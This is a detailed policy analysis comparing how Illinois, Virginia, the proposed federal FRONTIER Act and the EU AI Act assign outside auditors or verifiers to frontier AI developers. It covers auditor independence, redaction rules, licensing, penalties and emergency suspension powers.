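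To protect its secrets, the developer may also require the auditor to work on its premises and may restrict note-taking, copying and the removal of documents. Some restrictions are necessary, because a stolen audit file could reveal how to get past a model's safeguards. But an auditor without notes would find it hard to defend a conclusion two years later. The Act also requires audits to be consistent with "generally accepted auditing standards", which in financial auditing include keeping a record of the evidence. It has no provision for cases where a developer's security rules prevent the auditor from keeping one.

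Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the Attorney General and the Illinois Emergency Management Agency. Even if those officials request access to the report, the audit provisions entitle them only to a redacted version. The developer must keep the full report while it deploys the model and for five years afterward. Another part of the Act exempts any unredacted audit report that officials possess from public records requests, so the drafters evidently expected the state to obtain one sometimes, perhaps through a lawsuit.

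The developer makes the redactions, on the same grounds as a California IVO and with a similar duty to explain each one. Suppose it redacted a finding that it had skipped three tests to meet a launch date, and cited trade secrets. The Attorney General would see only the blacked-out passage and that explanation. The auditor would know the explanation was false but might be bound by a confidentiality agreement. The committee analysis that CalMatters collects with SB 813 describes a proposal from Anthropic under which the evaluator would publish a view on whether the developer's redactions were appropriate. Illinois could add the same requirement without exposing any secrets.

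### Who may perform the audit

An auditor needs "demonstrated competence", including having employed or contracted with people who have technical expertise in frontier model safety. An accounting firm could presumably qualify by having hired such people for earlier work. The developer chooses the auditor and doesn't need approval from any state body.

James and Chase Malackowski, who have a commercial interest as founders of an AI assurance company, pointed out in The Korea Times that Illinois has no license, certification or registry for these auditors, and no board to discipline them. Illinois will have a list of the companies that need audits, because large developers must file a statement with the emergency agency naming their main owners. California's AB 1405, by contrast, will register AI auditors.

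The main independence rule is that neither party may have a "financial interest" in the other. The Act does not define the phrase, and some of the most important relationships are hard to classify.

| Relationship between auditor and developer | What the Act's wording supports |
|---|---|
| The developer pays for the audit | Allowed, unless the payment depends on the results |
| The developer provides most of the auditor's income | No limit |
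| The auditor had a paid research contract that ended last year | Probably allowed; there is no waiting period |
| The auditor has a research contract that is still running | Unclear |
| The auditor gets free use of the developer's models for research | Unclear |
| The auditor owns shares in the developer, or the reverse | Forbidden |
| A member of the audit team owns shares in the developer | The report must disclose it; whether the ban also applies is unclear |
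| The auditor helped to write the developer's framework | Not mentioned, though the audit must be "independent" |

The audit fee cannot be a forbidden interest, because the next sentence of the Act allows it. Whether the past research contract is forbidden is less clear. The ban applies when a party "has" an interest, in the present tense, so a contract that the developer has paid in full would probably not count. A court might decide otherwise if the developer still owed the auditor money or had promised to renew the contract.

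The Malackowskis think many specialist evaluation groups are disqualified because they have research relationships with the companies they would examine. They call this "the one arrangement the statute forbids". That goes further than the Act, which forbids only a financial interest and does not mention research, so an unpaid collaboration may not be covered.

A strict reading would exclude many of the people who understand frontier models best and leave most of the work to accounting firms, while a lenient one would admit a laboratory that received $5 million from a developer last year and hopes for the same amount next year. Illinois could have avoided this choice by setting a numerical limit, for example by capping the share of an auditor's income that can come from a developer or requiring a waiting period after a contract ends. The question may stay open until the Attorney General takes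 a developer to court over its choice of auditor. The emergency agency can also recommend changes to the Act in its annual report, first due by January 1, 2029, a year after the audits begin.

Without a disciplinary board, oversight has to rely heavily on auditors' concern for their reputations. The Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group, argues in *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* (2026) that auditors have a great deal to lose, citing Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books and collapsed as a result. But that audit's failures came to light because Enron went bankrupt, and a poor audit of a safety framework might never be discovered unless a catastrophe followed. Financial auditors also need licenses, which they can lose for misconduct much less serious than Arthur Andersen's.

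MultiState estimated that the 2028 start leaves about a year and a half to build the expertise. The audit requirement guarantees the new auditors some customers, which California's voluntary scheme does not, but a developer facing a legal deadline may hire whoever is available.

### Virginia's study

Virginia considered licensing verifiers in 2026 but ended up with a study instead. Delegate Cliff Hayes introduced HB 797 in January, and Senator Angelia Williams Graves introduced a companion bill, the Virginia General Assembly's *Senate Bill No. 384* (2026). Under both bills, the Virginia Information Technologies Agency would have licensed IVOs. Each applicant would have proposed its own definition of acceptable risk and its own targets, as in California's January bill.

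The Virginia plan was stricter than California's 2025 bill in several ways. It required applicants to demonstrate their independence from the AI industry, whereas California's bill only required the Attorney General to consider it. The Virginia agency could license an IVO only for the risks the IVO knew how to measure, so a group with good cybersecurity tests but poor biological ones would have received a license only for cybersecurity. The agency also had to revoke a license if a verified model caused material harm of the kind the IVO was supposed to prevent, although it could first give the IVO a chance to correct the problem.

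The House Appropriations Committee's version of the Virginia General Assembly's *House Bill No. 797* (2026) let an IVO update its tests at once but required it to notify the agency of any material change. The agency then had 180 days to reject the change. This is more workable than holding an IVO to a three-year-old plan, but 180 days is long enough in this field that an IVO could have verified several models with a bad test before the agency rejected it.

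Joining the scheme would have been voluntary, and developers that joined would have gained no protection from lawsuits. The liability shield in the committee's version covered only the state, its officials and its advisers.

The House passed HB 797 by 79 votes to 19 on February 16. A Senate committee then replaced the bill's contents with a study, and the Senate passed that version 40 to 0, according to FastDemocracy's *Artificial intelligence; framework for person/entity acting as an independent verification org* (2026). The governor approved it on April 8.

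The law, printed in the Virginia General Assembly's *2026 Virginia Uncodified Acts* (2026), requires the state's Joint Commission on Technology and Science to report by November 1, 2026, on whether a framework for IVOs is feasible. It creates no verifiers and offers developers no legal benefit. The commission must consider the size of the risks, whether anyone can measure them, existing standards and testing methods, what other states do, and the cost. If it favors a framework, it must also consider whether the state could license IVOs and which agency should do so. The law does not list what a developer would gain from verification, the most disputed question in California, among the topics to consider.

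Fathom (2026) announced that Virginia had become "the first state to advance" the IVO framework through legislation. That description is generous, because the legislature approved only a study, with a budget of $25,000. A licensing bill could follow in 2027 if the commission recommends one.

Ohio's HB 628 and Connecticut's SB 5 also deal with IVOs. In October 2026, the Transparency Coalition listed only California, Illinois and Virginia as having passed new laws on outside audits that year. The list may be incomplete, so it does not show whether either bill passed. It also does not show what legal benefit either bill offered.

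### The dispute over a patchwork

TechNet objects to a patchwork of state standards. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, also call the laws that Illinois has joined a patchwork. But Davis Wright Tremaine, another law firm, notes in *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) that the Illinois definitions, thresholds and structure closely follow those of California and New York. A developer can probably write one framework for all three states with small additions.

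The objection applies more strongly to auditors. Suppose five states each required an annual audit of the same framework, at $2 million per audit. If each state insisted on its own auditor, the developer would pay $10 million a year and show its secrets to five teams. If the states accepted one another's audits, it would pay $2 million and admit one team. The extra $8 million would buy some protection against a single auditor's mistakes, but much of it would pay for repeating the same checks.

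The states' rules can also conflict. Virginia's licensing bills would have made an IVO keep all the documents from its assessments for ten years, while Illinois lets a developer forbid its auditor from keeping any. An organization that wanted to do the Virginia assessment and the Illinois audit in one visit would have needed the developer to waive that right.

Illinois dealt with part of this problem. Its Act bars cities and counties from regulating frontier models. It also lets a developer comply by following a federal law instead, provided that the emergency agency has found the federal law substantially equivalent, including its audit requirement. It has no such provision for an audit in another state. (Congress could end the dispute by overriding the state laws altogether.)

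The case for letting states try several designs is that nobody knows which one works. By 2029 Illinois should have published its first audit reports, and anyone will be able to see how many found a material deviation, how much the developers redacted, and who conducted the audits. California may have designated its first IVOs by then, and their experience could show whether developers will pay for an assessment that no law requires. Congress would have had neither kind of evidence if it had imposed a single design in 2026. Virginia's commission already has to study other states' methods before it recommends its own.

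These state experiments have limits because the same few companies operate in every state. If a model causes no disaster in 2028, nobody will know whether the Illinois audit, the California framework or luck was responsible. Illinois legislators have also in effect chosen an audit for models used nationwide, though residents of other states had no vote on it.

Differences between states' standards are riskier when verification is voluntary. A developer cannot avoid the audit Illinois requires by obtaining a milder one in another state. But if several states licensed verifiers and let developers choose among them, a company could get its model verified wherever the standards were lowest and advertise the result everywhere. States could prevent some of this by agreeing on minimum standards for verifiers while letting each state choose its own tests.

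## The federal FRONTIER Act: licensed verifiers that developers must hire

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require the largest developers of frontier models to hire an IVO licensed by the Department of Commerce. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the bill on July 23, 2026. It would go further than California, which plans to designate verifiers but leaves hiring them optional, and Illinois, which requires audits by firms that need no license.

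The FRONTIER Act is closer to Hadfield and Clark's regulatory market than any of the state bills are, because the largest companies could not opt out. But an IVO could only report what it found and recommend changes. It could not fine its clients or set requirements for them.

### Which developers need a verifier

The bill covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, the same threshold as in Illinois. A developer's duties depend on its revenue and its spending on AI development, both counted over three years and including affiliated companies.

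| Developer | Revenue | AI development spending | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Any | Any | Publish a report on each new model; report serious safety incidents |
| Large | Over $50 million | At least $1 billion | Also publish and follow a safety framework; hire an outside auditor every year |
| Very large | Over $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Also retain a licensed IVO |

A developer has to pass both financial thresholds to move up a level. A start-up that had spent $15 billion of its investors' money but earned only $3 billion would need the yearly audit but wouldn't have to hire an IVO. Representative Scott Franklin, a co-sponsor, said in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte, 2026) that tying the rules to investment spares smaller innovators from red tape. That makes sense for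 most start-ups, but a model that sells poorly can be just as dangerous as one that sells well.

The Department of Commerce could raise these thresholds by regulation but could not lower them. It may turn out to need the authority to lower them instead, because developers need less computing power to reach the same level of ability as training methods improve. A dangerous model could one day be trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, and only Congress could then bring it under the law.

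The yearly audit closely follows the Illinois one. In both, the auditor needs no license and may not accept a contingent fee. The federal version adds a right of access to staff and computer systems. The department would also have to set minimum requirements for frameworks and review those requirements every year, which makes weak frameworks harder to write.

### Getting and losing a license

A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, would license the IVOs. The Secretary of Commerce would appoint this person, who would have 180 days after the bill became law to write the licensing rules.

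An applicant would submit a plan describing its tests, the subcontractors it would use, its assessors' qualifications, how it would keep the tests up to date, and how it would prescribe fixes and check that developers made them. The Under Secretary could grant a license only after finding that the applicant "has demonstrated its independence" from the AI industry and that every element of its plan was adequate. Panels of experts on particular risks could advise the Under Secretary, which might help if the office knew a lot about cyberattacks but little about biological viruses.

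The bill doesn't define independence. The Under Secretary's rules would have to make IVOs report their funding and income and audit their own staff and leadership for ties to the industry. The rules would not have to limit how much of an IVO's income came from one developer, even though the bill would probably create only a handful of customers. The bill bans contingent fees only for the yearly compliance auditor, who checks paperwork. The Under Secretary could extend the ban to IVOs and probably would, but it is odd that the bill doesn't do so itself, since IVOs judge whether the model is safe enough.

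The Under Secretary would have to revoke a license on finding any of the following:

- the IVO's plan is materially misleading or inaccurate;
- the IVO departs from its plan in a way that materially impairs its work;
- a material change compromises its independence;
- new technology has made its methods obsolete;
- it has failed to meet its obligations under the bill;
- models it verified do not achieve the required level of safety.

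The last ground does not apply if the IVO had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to carry out. This gives the IVO a good reason to be strict even if it might lose a client, because overlooking a flaw puts its whole business at risk. The exception may also encourage IVOs to protect themselves by making dozens of recommendations, so that their reports already cover any problem that occurs later.

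The threat works only if someone finds the flaws an IVO missed, as in Bova and colleagues' model of vigilant incentives. The bill helps by letting the Under Secretary order a further assessment at any time to reproduce or validate an IVO's findings. The Under Secretary could presumably require a different IVO to do it.

Loss of the license is also the only penalty for a bad verifier. The bill forbids an IVO to knowingly misrepresent or omit anything material, but sets no fine for doing so. It also protects IVOs from nearly all lawsuits over catastrophes caused by models they assessed. The only exception is a claim for death or serious physical injury, which requires clear and convincing evidence of willful misconduct. If an IVO deliberately hid a flaw and the model then destroyed $5 billion of electrical equipment without hurting anyone, the owners could not sue the IVO.

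A practical argument for this immunity is that a verifier with $20 million a year in revenue could never pay for a catastrophe, and without protection it might find no insurer and leave the market. But protection for honest mistakes would have solved that problem without also shielding verifiers that deliberately conceal property risks. The developer gets no immunity for hiring an IVO.

### What the verifier would judge

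An IVO would examine a developer's safety framework, management, risk monitoring and safeguards, including those for models used only inside the company. It would decide how often to report, with a minimum of once every six months. If it learned that an earlier favorable conclusion no longer held, it would have seven days to send another report.

The developer would have to give the IVO timely access to unredacted materials, records, staff and systems. Any security restrictions on that access would have to be reasonable and "narrowly tailored", and the IVO would describe any serious limits in its report. The Under Secretary and the federal Attorney General could see the full report and the evidence behind it on request, unlike their counterparts in Illinois.

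The developer would also publish a redacted version. If an official thought the developer had redacted too much, the Under Secretary would have 30 days to review the redactions. A developer that skipped three tests and redacted that fact as a trade secret could no longer count on the claim going unchecked.

The sole purpose of this access is to let the verifier judge whether the developer achieves "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines catastrophic risk much as Illinois does. Mitigation is acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each.

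A developer can meet this standard without taking every precaution that is worth its cost. Suppose a model would bring $200 billion of benefits and has a 1 percent chance of causing a $5 trillion catastrophe. The expected harm is $50 billion, so the model passes. A $1 billion safeguard that halved the risk would prevent $25 billion of expected harm, but the standard doesn't require it. Negligence depends on whether a precaution was worth its cost, so a court might well find the developer careless for omitting the safeguard, and the bill doesn't protect it from that lawsuit.

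The risks and benefits would also be very hard to estimate. The Center for Democracy & Technology points out that it is difficult to predict how people will use or misuse an AI system, and that there is little expert consensus on the key risks. Estimating the benefits is a job better suited to economists than to people who test models, but an IVO would have to do that too. Two honest IVOs could reach opposite conclusions about the same model, and the developer would be free to hire the more optimistic one. The bill requires the Under Secretary to set minimum requirements for assessments, and the Under Secretary could use them to narrow the disagreement by specifying how IVOs should count benefits.

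### One failed assessment, day by day

Suppose an IVO finds that users can get past a released model's safeguards and get help with a biological weapon beyond what they could find in public sources. It recommends that the developer switch off some of the model's biology skills while fixing the safeguards. The developer thinks this is excessive.

| Latest day | What has to happen |
|---|---|
| 0 | The IVO sends its report to the developer and the Under Secretary at the same time |
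| 14 | The developer tells the IVO what it has done or intends to do |
| 21 | The IVO gives the developer a signed opinion on whether that is adequate |
| 30 | The developer sends this opinion to the Under Secretary, and publishes a summary and a redacted report |

State attorneys general who opt in would also receive the IVO's reports. Because the government would learn of the failure on the first day, the developer could not hide the report and hire another verifier, as it could under California's law.

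But the government can do little with what it has learned. The developer must describe its response, but the bill doesn't expressly require the response to be adequate. The fines of up to $1 million a day are for failing to retain an IVO, denying it access, missing a report or misleading the Under Secretary. For a company with annual revenue of $50 billion, a full year of fines at the maximum would be about 0.7 percent of revenue, which is much heavier than the Illinois penalties. A developer that honestly reported that it would do nothing until its next release might owe no fine. The Under Secretary could order another assessment or tighten the rules for all developers' frameworks, but the model would stay on the market in the meantime.

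Fathom (2026), which supports the bill, complained about this gap on the day the bill was introduced. It wants the government to have more ways to push companies to fix known weaknesses early, "rather than only once a catastrophe is imminent". One way might be to order a company to complete a recommended repair by a fixed date, with a daily fine for delay.

If the IVO decides that the failure poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary may then suspend or restrict the model's development, release or internal use. The developer normally gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, but the Secretary can skip this step if the danger is too immediate to allow it. Violating an order carries a penalty of up to $10 million a day, and anyone who does so willfully could face up to ten years in prison.

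The first order is provisional and lasts at most 45 days. The developer has ten days to request a hearing, and the Secretary must rule within 30 days of the request. If both use all their time, the ruling comes on day 40, which leaves the Secretary five days to issue a final order. A final order lasts 90 days and is renewable, but the Secretary can issue one only while the provisional order is in force, and cannot issue a second provisional order on the same facts. If the Secretary missed the deadline, the department would therefore have to let the model go back on sale.

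The seriousness of Fathom's gap depends partly on how "imminent" is read. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk". Since a catastrophic risk is only a foreseeable and material chance of disaster, almost any serious weakness in a released model could count as a present one. The Secretary could argue for that reading, and a court might accept it. But it would make "imminent" nearly meaningless, and a Secretary who preferred not to act could easily adopt the narrower reading. The Secretary decides, whatever the IVO advises. The bill also bars every other federal official, including the President, from restricting a model in any other way on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk.

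### What changed after the June draft

The bill grew out of a 269-page discussion draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, which Obernolte and Trahan released on June 4. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* describes the draft's scheme for verifiers, and the main differences are these:

| | June draft | July bill |
|---|---|---|
| Licensing office | Center for AI Standards and Innovation | New Under Secretary for AI Security |
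| Who must retain an IVO | Developers with over $500 million in revenue | Developers with over $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI spending over three years |
| Who checks compliance | A licensed IVO | An auditor without a license |
| Frequency of IVO reports | Twice a year | At least every six months, more often if the IVO chooses |
| Emergency orders | None in the summary | Secretary of Commerce may suspend a model |
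| State laws overridden | Those aimed at AI model development, for three years | Those on three subjects related to catastrophic risk, with no end date |

The change of office may matter most because supervising IVOs well takes people who could have worked for an IVO or a developer, and they are expensive to hire. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, formerly the U.S. AI Safety Institute, already exists, though Congress has never formally authorized it, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. The draft would have authorized $100 million a year for the center, up from $15 million, and let it pay experts more than the normal federal salary. The July bill itself authorizes no budget for the Under Secretary, and its only fees cover the cost of registering developers.

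The draft required audits every six months, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). The new version keeps that as the minimum frequency and lets the IVO report more often if a developer's models are changing quickly. This is an improvement, but an IVO that wants to keep its client may rarely report more often than it has to.

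Splitting the compliance audit from the IVO's assessment lets accounting firms do the audit, which is simpler, and should leave scarce experts more time for the assessment. But developers between the two upper thresholds no longer face any licensed examiner. The draft also protected whistleblowers at AI companies, and the July bill does not. This omission could weaken verification, because employees are often the first to know what their company has not shown an outside assessor.

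The July bill gives verifiers less protection from liability than the summary of the draft does. The summary describes IVOs as immune from claims over models they have audited and lists no exception for willful misconduct.

The bill would still take a long time to have any effect. A very large developer must hire an IVO within a year after the Under Secretary licenses the first one with room for clients. The bill sets no deadline for that first license, and if no applicant qualified, the duty to hire would never begin. If the Under Secretary used the full 180 days to write rules and then took six months to license someone, developers could wait about two years after enactment to hire an IVO, and the first reports might arrive six months later.

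### What would happen to state laws

Congress can override, or preempt, state laws. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risk, outside auditing and verification of that risk, or incident reports. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan lists California's 2025 frontier law, New York's RAISE Act and the Illinois audit law as the targets.

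California's 2026 laws would probably remain mostly in force under the FRONTIER Act, since SB 813 does not oblige developers to do anything. But a California designation would not count as a federal license, so an organization that wanted the biggest clients would need the federal license and might not bother with California's designation.

The June draft would have preempted more state law than the July version. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) listed a California law requiring summaries of training data, and part of another on marking AI-generated content, among the laws the draft would have overridden. Neither concerns catastrophic risk, so the July version appears not to override them. But the July version's preemption is permanent, whereas the draft's would have expired after three years to make Congress reconsider it.

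There is also a gap in timing. The preemption has no delayed start, while large developers would have a year to publish their federal frameworks. California already requires such frameworks, so for up to a year a developer might not have to follow either version. (The word "new" could be read to save laws already in force, but the sponsors' summary points the other way.)

Trahan has since proposed making the federal rules only a minimum, so that states could keep or pass more protective laws. She released a summary of the proposal on November 19 but had not released the full text by November 29, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Whether the Illinois audit survives would depend on how that text defines "more protective".

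### Where the bill stands in Congress

The bill, H.R. 9925, went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee and, for some provisions, to the Science Committee (LegiScan, *US HB9925*). Obernolte said in September that he hoped for a hearing in November, and that the House might vote in December on a package combining the bill with other parts of the June draft (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

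The elections on November 3 then gave Democrats majorities in both chambers from January, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Representative Frank Pallone of New Jersey is likely to take over the Energy and Commerce Committee, according to *Energy and Commerce Committee Faces New Direction After Midterm Elections* (Keith, 2026). Bills that have not become law expire with the old Congress at the start of January, so the sponsors would have to reintroduce theirs.

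### The case against the bill

House Democrats' commission on AI said the June draft fell short of the scale of the problem, according to McGuireWoods' *The Great American AI Act* (2026), and Tech Times described a revolt over the draft's treatment of state consumer protections. The July bill partly addresses these criticisms by no longer overriding every state law aimed at model development. Like the draft, it keeps general consumer, privacy and civil rights laws.

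A harder objection is that an administration that disliked the scheme could license lenient IVOs, or none, while states were barred from requiring anything better. The official who licenses the verifiers would serve under a Secretary whom the President appoints, and the White House has been skeptical of strict requirements on AI companies, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026). State attorneys general who opt in could sue developers for breaking the federal rules, but could not license an IVO, revoke a license or issue an emergency order. This is a good reason to prefer the November 19 version, which would let a state keep a stronger audit of its own.

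That version removes the reason some in industry want a federal law. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, claims that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Almost all of that is extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI, and Broadband Breakfast notes that the figure rests on the group's own assumptions. Companies' complaint about repeated audits is fair, but states could solve much of the problem by accepting the federal assessment. Developers might also object to the emergency powers, because no court could review a provisional order until the Secretary had issued a final one, except on constitutional grounds, and 45 days is a long time for a company whose main product is one model.

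Supporters value the bill's flexibility. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, called it the most promising legislative proposal so far for addressing the risks of frontier AI, because it leaves detailed technical standards out of the law. But that flexibility would also let the Under Secretary decide, through regulations, most of what makes a verifier independent.

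### What developers and the White House have accepted

Large developers are less opposed to outside audits than this dispute might suggest. At the conference Saxena covered, Representative Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, said that both large developers and safety advocates already supported third-party auditing.

Anthropic's June 2026 proposals go further than the bill in some respects. Evaluators would publish their own conclusions, whereas the bill has the developer publish the IVO's report. The government could block a model that failed its tests even if no catastrophe was imminent. Anthropic has also endorsed pooled funding, while under the bill each developer would choose its own IVO and presumably pay it directly.

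OpenAI supports required audits but has not endorsed the whole bill. Required audits are easy to separate from the rest of the bill because only the IVO's assessment judges whether a company's promises were good enough, and an unfavorable finding could lead to a suspension.

The White House accord of September 29, 2026 also calls for an external auditor, but it is voluntary, so a company that ignored it would not face the bill's fines of $1 million a day. No IVOs are federally licensed yet, so whoever picks an auditor under the accord has to judge its competence and independence without relying on a license. If the company picks, it can look for a lenient auditor, as developers can today when they contract with evaluators.

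## Europe's notified bodies: private certifiers under state supervision

A notified body is a private assessor that an EU member state authorizes to check products against EU law. Notified bodies were already certifying medical devices in the 1990s, and the EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, adds some AI systems to their work. Where the Act requires a notified body's approval, a company cannot legally sell the system without it, so approval matters far more than a favorable report from an American verifier would. But the Act does not require a certificate for frontier models.

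### Who needs a certificate

The Act requires an assessment before sale only for "high-risk" systems. A system is high-risk if it serves one of several listed purposes, such as biometrics, education, employment or law enforcement. It is also high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of one, that EU product law already sends to an outside assessor, as it does with many medical devices. The European Commission's *Article 43* and the 2026 amendments divide the work as follows:

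| High-risk AI system | Who assesses it | Duties begin |
|---|---|---|
| Biometric system that fully follows harmonized standards | The developer or a notified body, as the developer prefers | December 2, 2027 |
| Other biometric systems | A notified body | December 2, 2027 |
| Systems for hiring, grading students and the other listed purposes | The developer | December 2, 2027 |
| Medical devices and other regulated products | Usually a notified body, under the law for that product | August 2, 2028 |

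Harmonized standards, the European technical standards that count as evidence of compliance with the law, are late. If neither these standards nor substitute specifications from the Commission are ready by December 2027, every developer of a biometric system will need an outside assessor. The assessor will be a public authority if police or immigration authorities are going to use the system, and a notified body otherwise.

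A company that makes software for ranking job applicants can sell it after checking its own product and procedures and declaring that they meet the law. The Commission may later require notified bodies to assess such software too, but it has to consider whether enough of them have the capacity. California's legislators faced the same difficulty when they wanted to require audits but there were not yet auditors to do them.

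Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act*, found a gap in the product rules. Medical device law lets most custom-made devices skip the outside assessor, even when a fault could kill. Because the AI Act relies on product law to decide which products are high-risk, AI inside those devices escapes its high-risk requirements altogether. (Jacobs and his coauthors work for Germany's accreditation body, which would gain work if more products needed outside assessment, but anyone can check this point in the two laws.)

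They also complained that many product assessments covered only the product. A single inspection proves little about a system that keeps learning after its release, so they wanted assessors to examine the developer's organization and keep monitoring it. In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, addressed this by adding the developer's quality management system, and continuing surveillance of that system, to product assessments.

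The Omnibus also postponed the high-risk duties, most of which would have begun in August 2026, because standards and national authorities were not ready. A system already on sale when its duties begin is exempt until its design changes significantly. A developer that sells its first emotion-recognition camera in November 2027 can keep selling identical cameras without a certificate, but those meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. This gives developers a reason to release products early, though AI companies update their systems so often that the exemption may not last long.

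### From application to designation

An organization applies to become a notified body through the notifying authority in its own country. It normally shows its competence through accreditation. Each country has one accreditation body, a nonprofit public authority, which checks the applicant against an international standard. According to Jacobs and colleagues, Europe's accreditation bodies recommend ISO/IEC 17065 for the AI Act's own procedure. This general standard for organizations that certify products covers how a certifier should work, but it cannot provide good tests for AI.

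If the authority is satisfied, it notifies the Commission and the other member states. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 30 Notification Procedure*, a copy of the relevant rules, lists what the notification must contain, including the types of AI the applicant may assess and proof of its competence. Other governments have good reason to look closely, because a certificate from one country allows a system to be sold across the EU. If they object, the Commission decides under *Article 30* whether the authorization is justified.

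A notified body's designation covers only particular kinds of AI, identified by codes that the Omnibus introduced. One set of codes identifies the use, such as emotion recognition, and another identifies the technology, such as image processing, generative AI or "Agentic AI". A laboratory experienced in face recognition could not certify a system built on a language model until an authority had approved the laboratory for that technology too. Virginia's licensing bills had a similar rule.

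Article 35 of the *EU AI Act* requires the Commission to publish an up-to-date list of designated bodies. The Omnibus does not include a count of them, but there appears to be a shortage. Medtech Insight's *Notified Bodies Warn Of Hurdles In The Way Of Their AI Designations* reports that some governments were late even in appointing the authorities that designate assessors of AI-enabled medical devices.

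To fill the gap, the Omnibus lets notified bodies that already work under product law assess the AI in those products before the bodies are designated under the AI Act. An authority must already have checked their independence, integrity, competence and staff. It's unclear how strictly authorities will apply this condition. For example, the officials who approved a body to inspect elevators probably never asked what it knew about machine learning.

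These bodies must apply for their AI designation by January 28, 2028. The Omnibus's introduction describes their temporary power as lasting 18 months from July 2026, which would end it about six months before the duties for products begin, but the operative text sets only the application deadline. If officials follow the introduction, a body that applies at the last moment could be unable to certify anything when manufacturers need it.

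### Strict about consulting, less so about fees

The European Commission's *Article 31* requires a notified body to be independent of the developer it assesses, the developer's competitors, and anyone else with an economic interest in the system. The body, its senior managers and its assessors may not help design, develop or market high-risk AI, or do consulting work that could compromise their judgment. Illinois law is less clear on this point.

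The developer still pays the notified body, and may choose any body designated for its kind of system. Article 31 doesn't limit the share of a body's income that can come from one client. It also has no specific rule on contingent fees, although the general duty of impartiality would presumably rule them out. A notified body with one large customer therefore has the same reason to please that customer as an American verifier would.

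Europe has a better defense against certifier shopping than California does. When a notified body refuses, suspends or withdraws its approval of a developer's quality management system, it must tell the other notified bodies, according to Springlex, a site that reproduces the Act. A second assessor would therefore know about the refusal and could ask why. This does not help if the developer chooses a lenient assessor first.

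For a small group of systems, the Omnibus has the Commission, rather than the developer, choose the notified body. This applies when a company builds a system on its own general-purpose model and the system needs an outside assessment. In practice these will mostly be biometric systems, because regulated products are largely excluded. The company applies to the Commission, which assigns the assessment to a notified body acting on the Commission's behalf. The Commission can withdraw the assignment at once if the work is poor. The company still pays the notified body directly.

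Under this arrangement, the developer pays for the assessor but the Commission chooses it. An assessor that wants more work therefore has to impress the Commission rather than the developer. The Commission might still choose badly, for example by favoring whoever finishes fastest, but unlike the developer, it isn't selling a product.

### Losing a designation

If a notifying authority has good reason to think that a notified body is failing, it must investigate and hear the body's side. It can then restrict, suspend or withdraw the designation. Under the Act's rules, as reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 36*, the body then has ten days to tell its clients. The authority has three months to report on the certificates the body issued, and must make the body suspend or withdraw any that it should not have granted.

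After a full withdrawal, the body's other certificates can remain valid for nine months. A national authority must first confirm that the systems pose no risk, and another notified body must take responsibility for them and finish its assessment within 12 months. The national authority can also extend the certificates three months at a time.

This is gentler on a certifier's clients than the revocation Ball proposed, so it gives them less reason to avoid a lax certifier. But it also makes withdrawal easier for officials, who don't have to take a dozen sound medical devices off the market to punish the company that certified them.

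A government might also protect its own country's certifiers. Article 37 of the *EU AI Act* requires the Commission to investigate when there is reason to doubt a notified body's competence, and the Commission can itself withdraw the designation if the member state does not act. The FRONTIER Act has no equivalent provision.

### General-purpose models take another route

The models behind products such as ChatGPT fall under a separate part of the Act, and notified bodies do not certify them. The Commission alone supervises them, through its AI Office. The Omnibus also gives the AI Office exclusive supervision of most systems, such as chatbots, that a developer builds on its own model.

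For those systems, the AI Office can enter a company's premises in the EU, copy records, question staff, order access to the system and appoint outside experts. A company that resists faces penalties of up to 5 percent of its average daily revenue for each day it refuses to comply. For a company with annual revenue of $50 billion, the maximum is nearly $7 million a day, compared with the FRONTIER Act's $1 million for denying a verifier access.

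A scientific panel of 60 independent experts has advised the AI Office since June 1, 2026. If the panel finds that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level, it can issue a "qualified alert", which allows the Commission to use its investigative powers. A third of the members can also ask the Commission to demand documents from a developer. The members advise an investigator and do not certify anything, so TNW's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026) overstates their role when it reports that Europe had "settled who verifies" before California decided who may be a verifier.

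The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, provides a role for private assessors. Developers can sign the code to show how they meet their legal duties. Its safety and security chapter, which covers the most capable models, calls for independent external evaluators to test a model in addition to the developer's own tests. Evaluators must have expertise in the particular risk, experience in testing models and adequate information security, and they must agree to protect any commercial secrets they see. These criteria do not limit how much of an evaluator's income may come from the developer.

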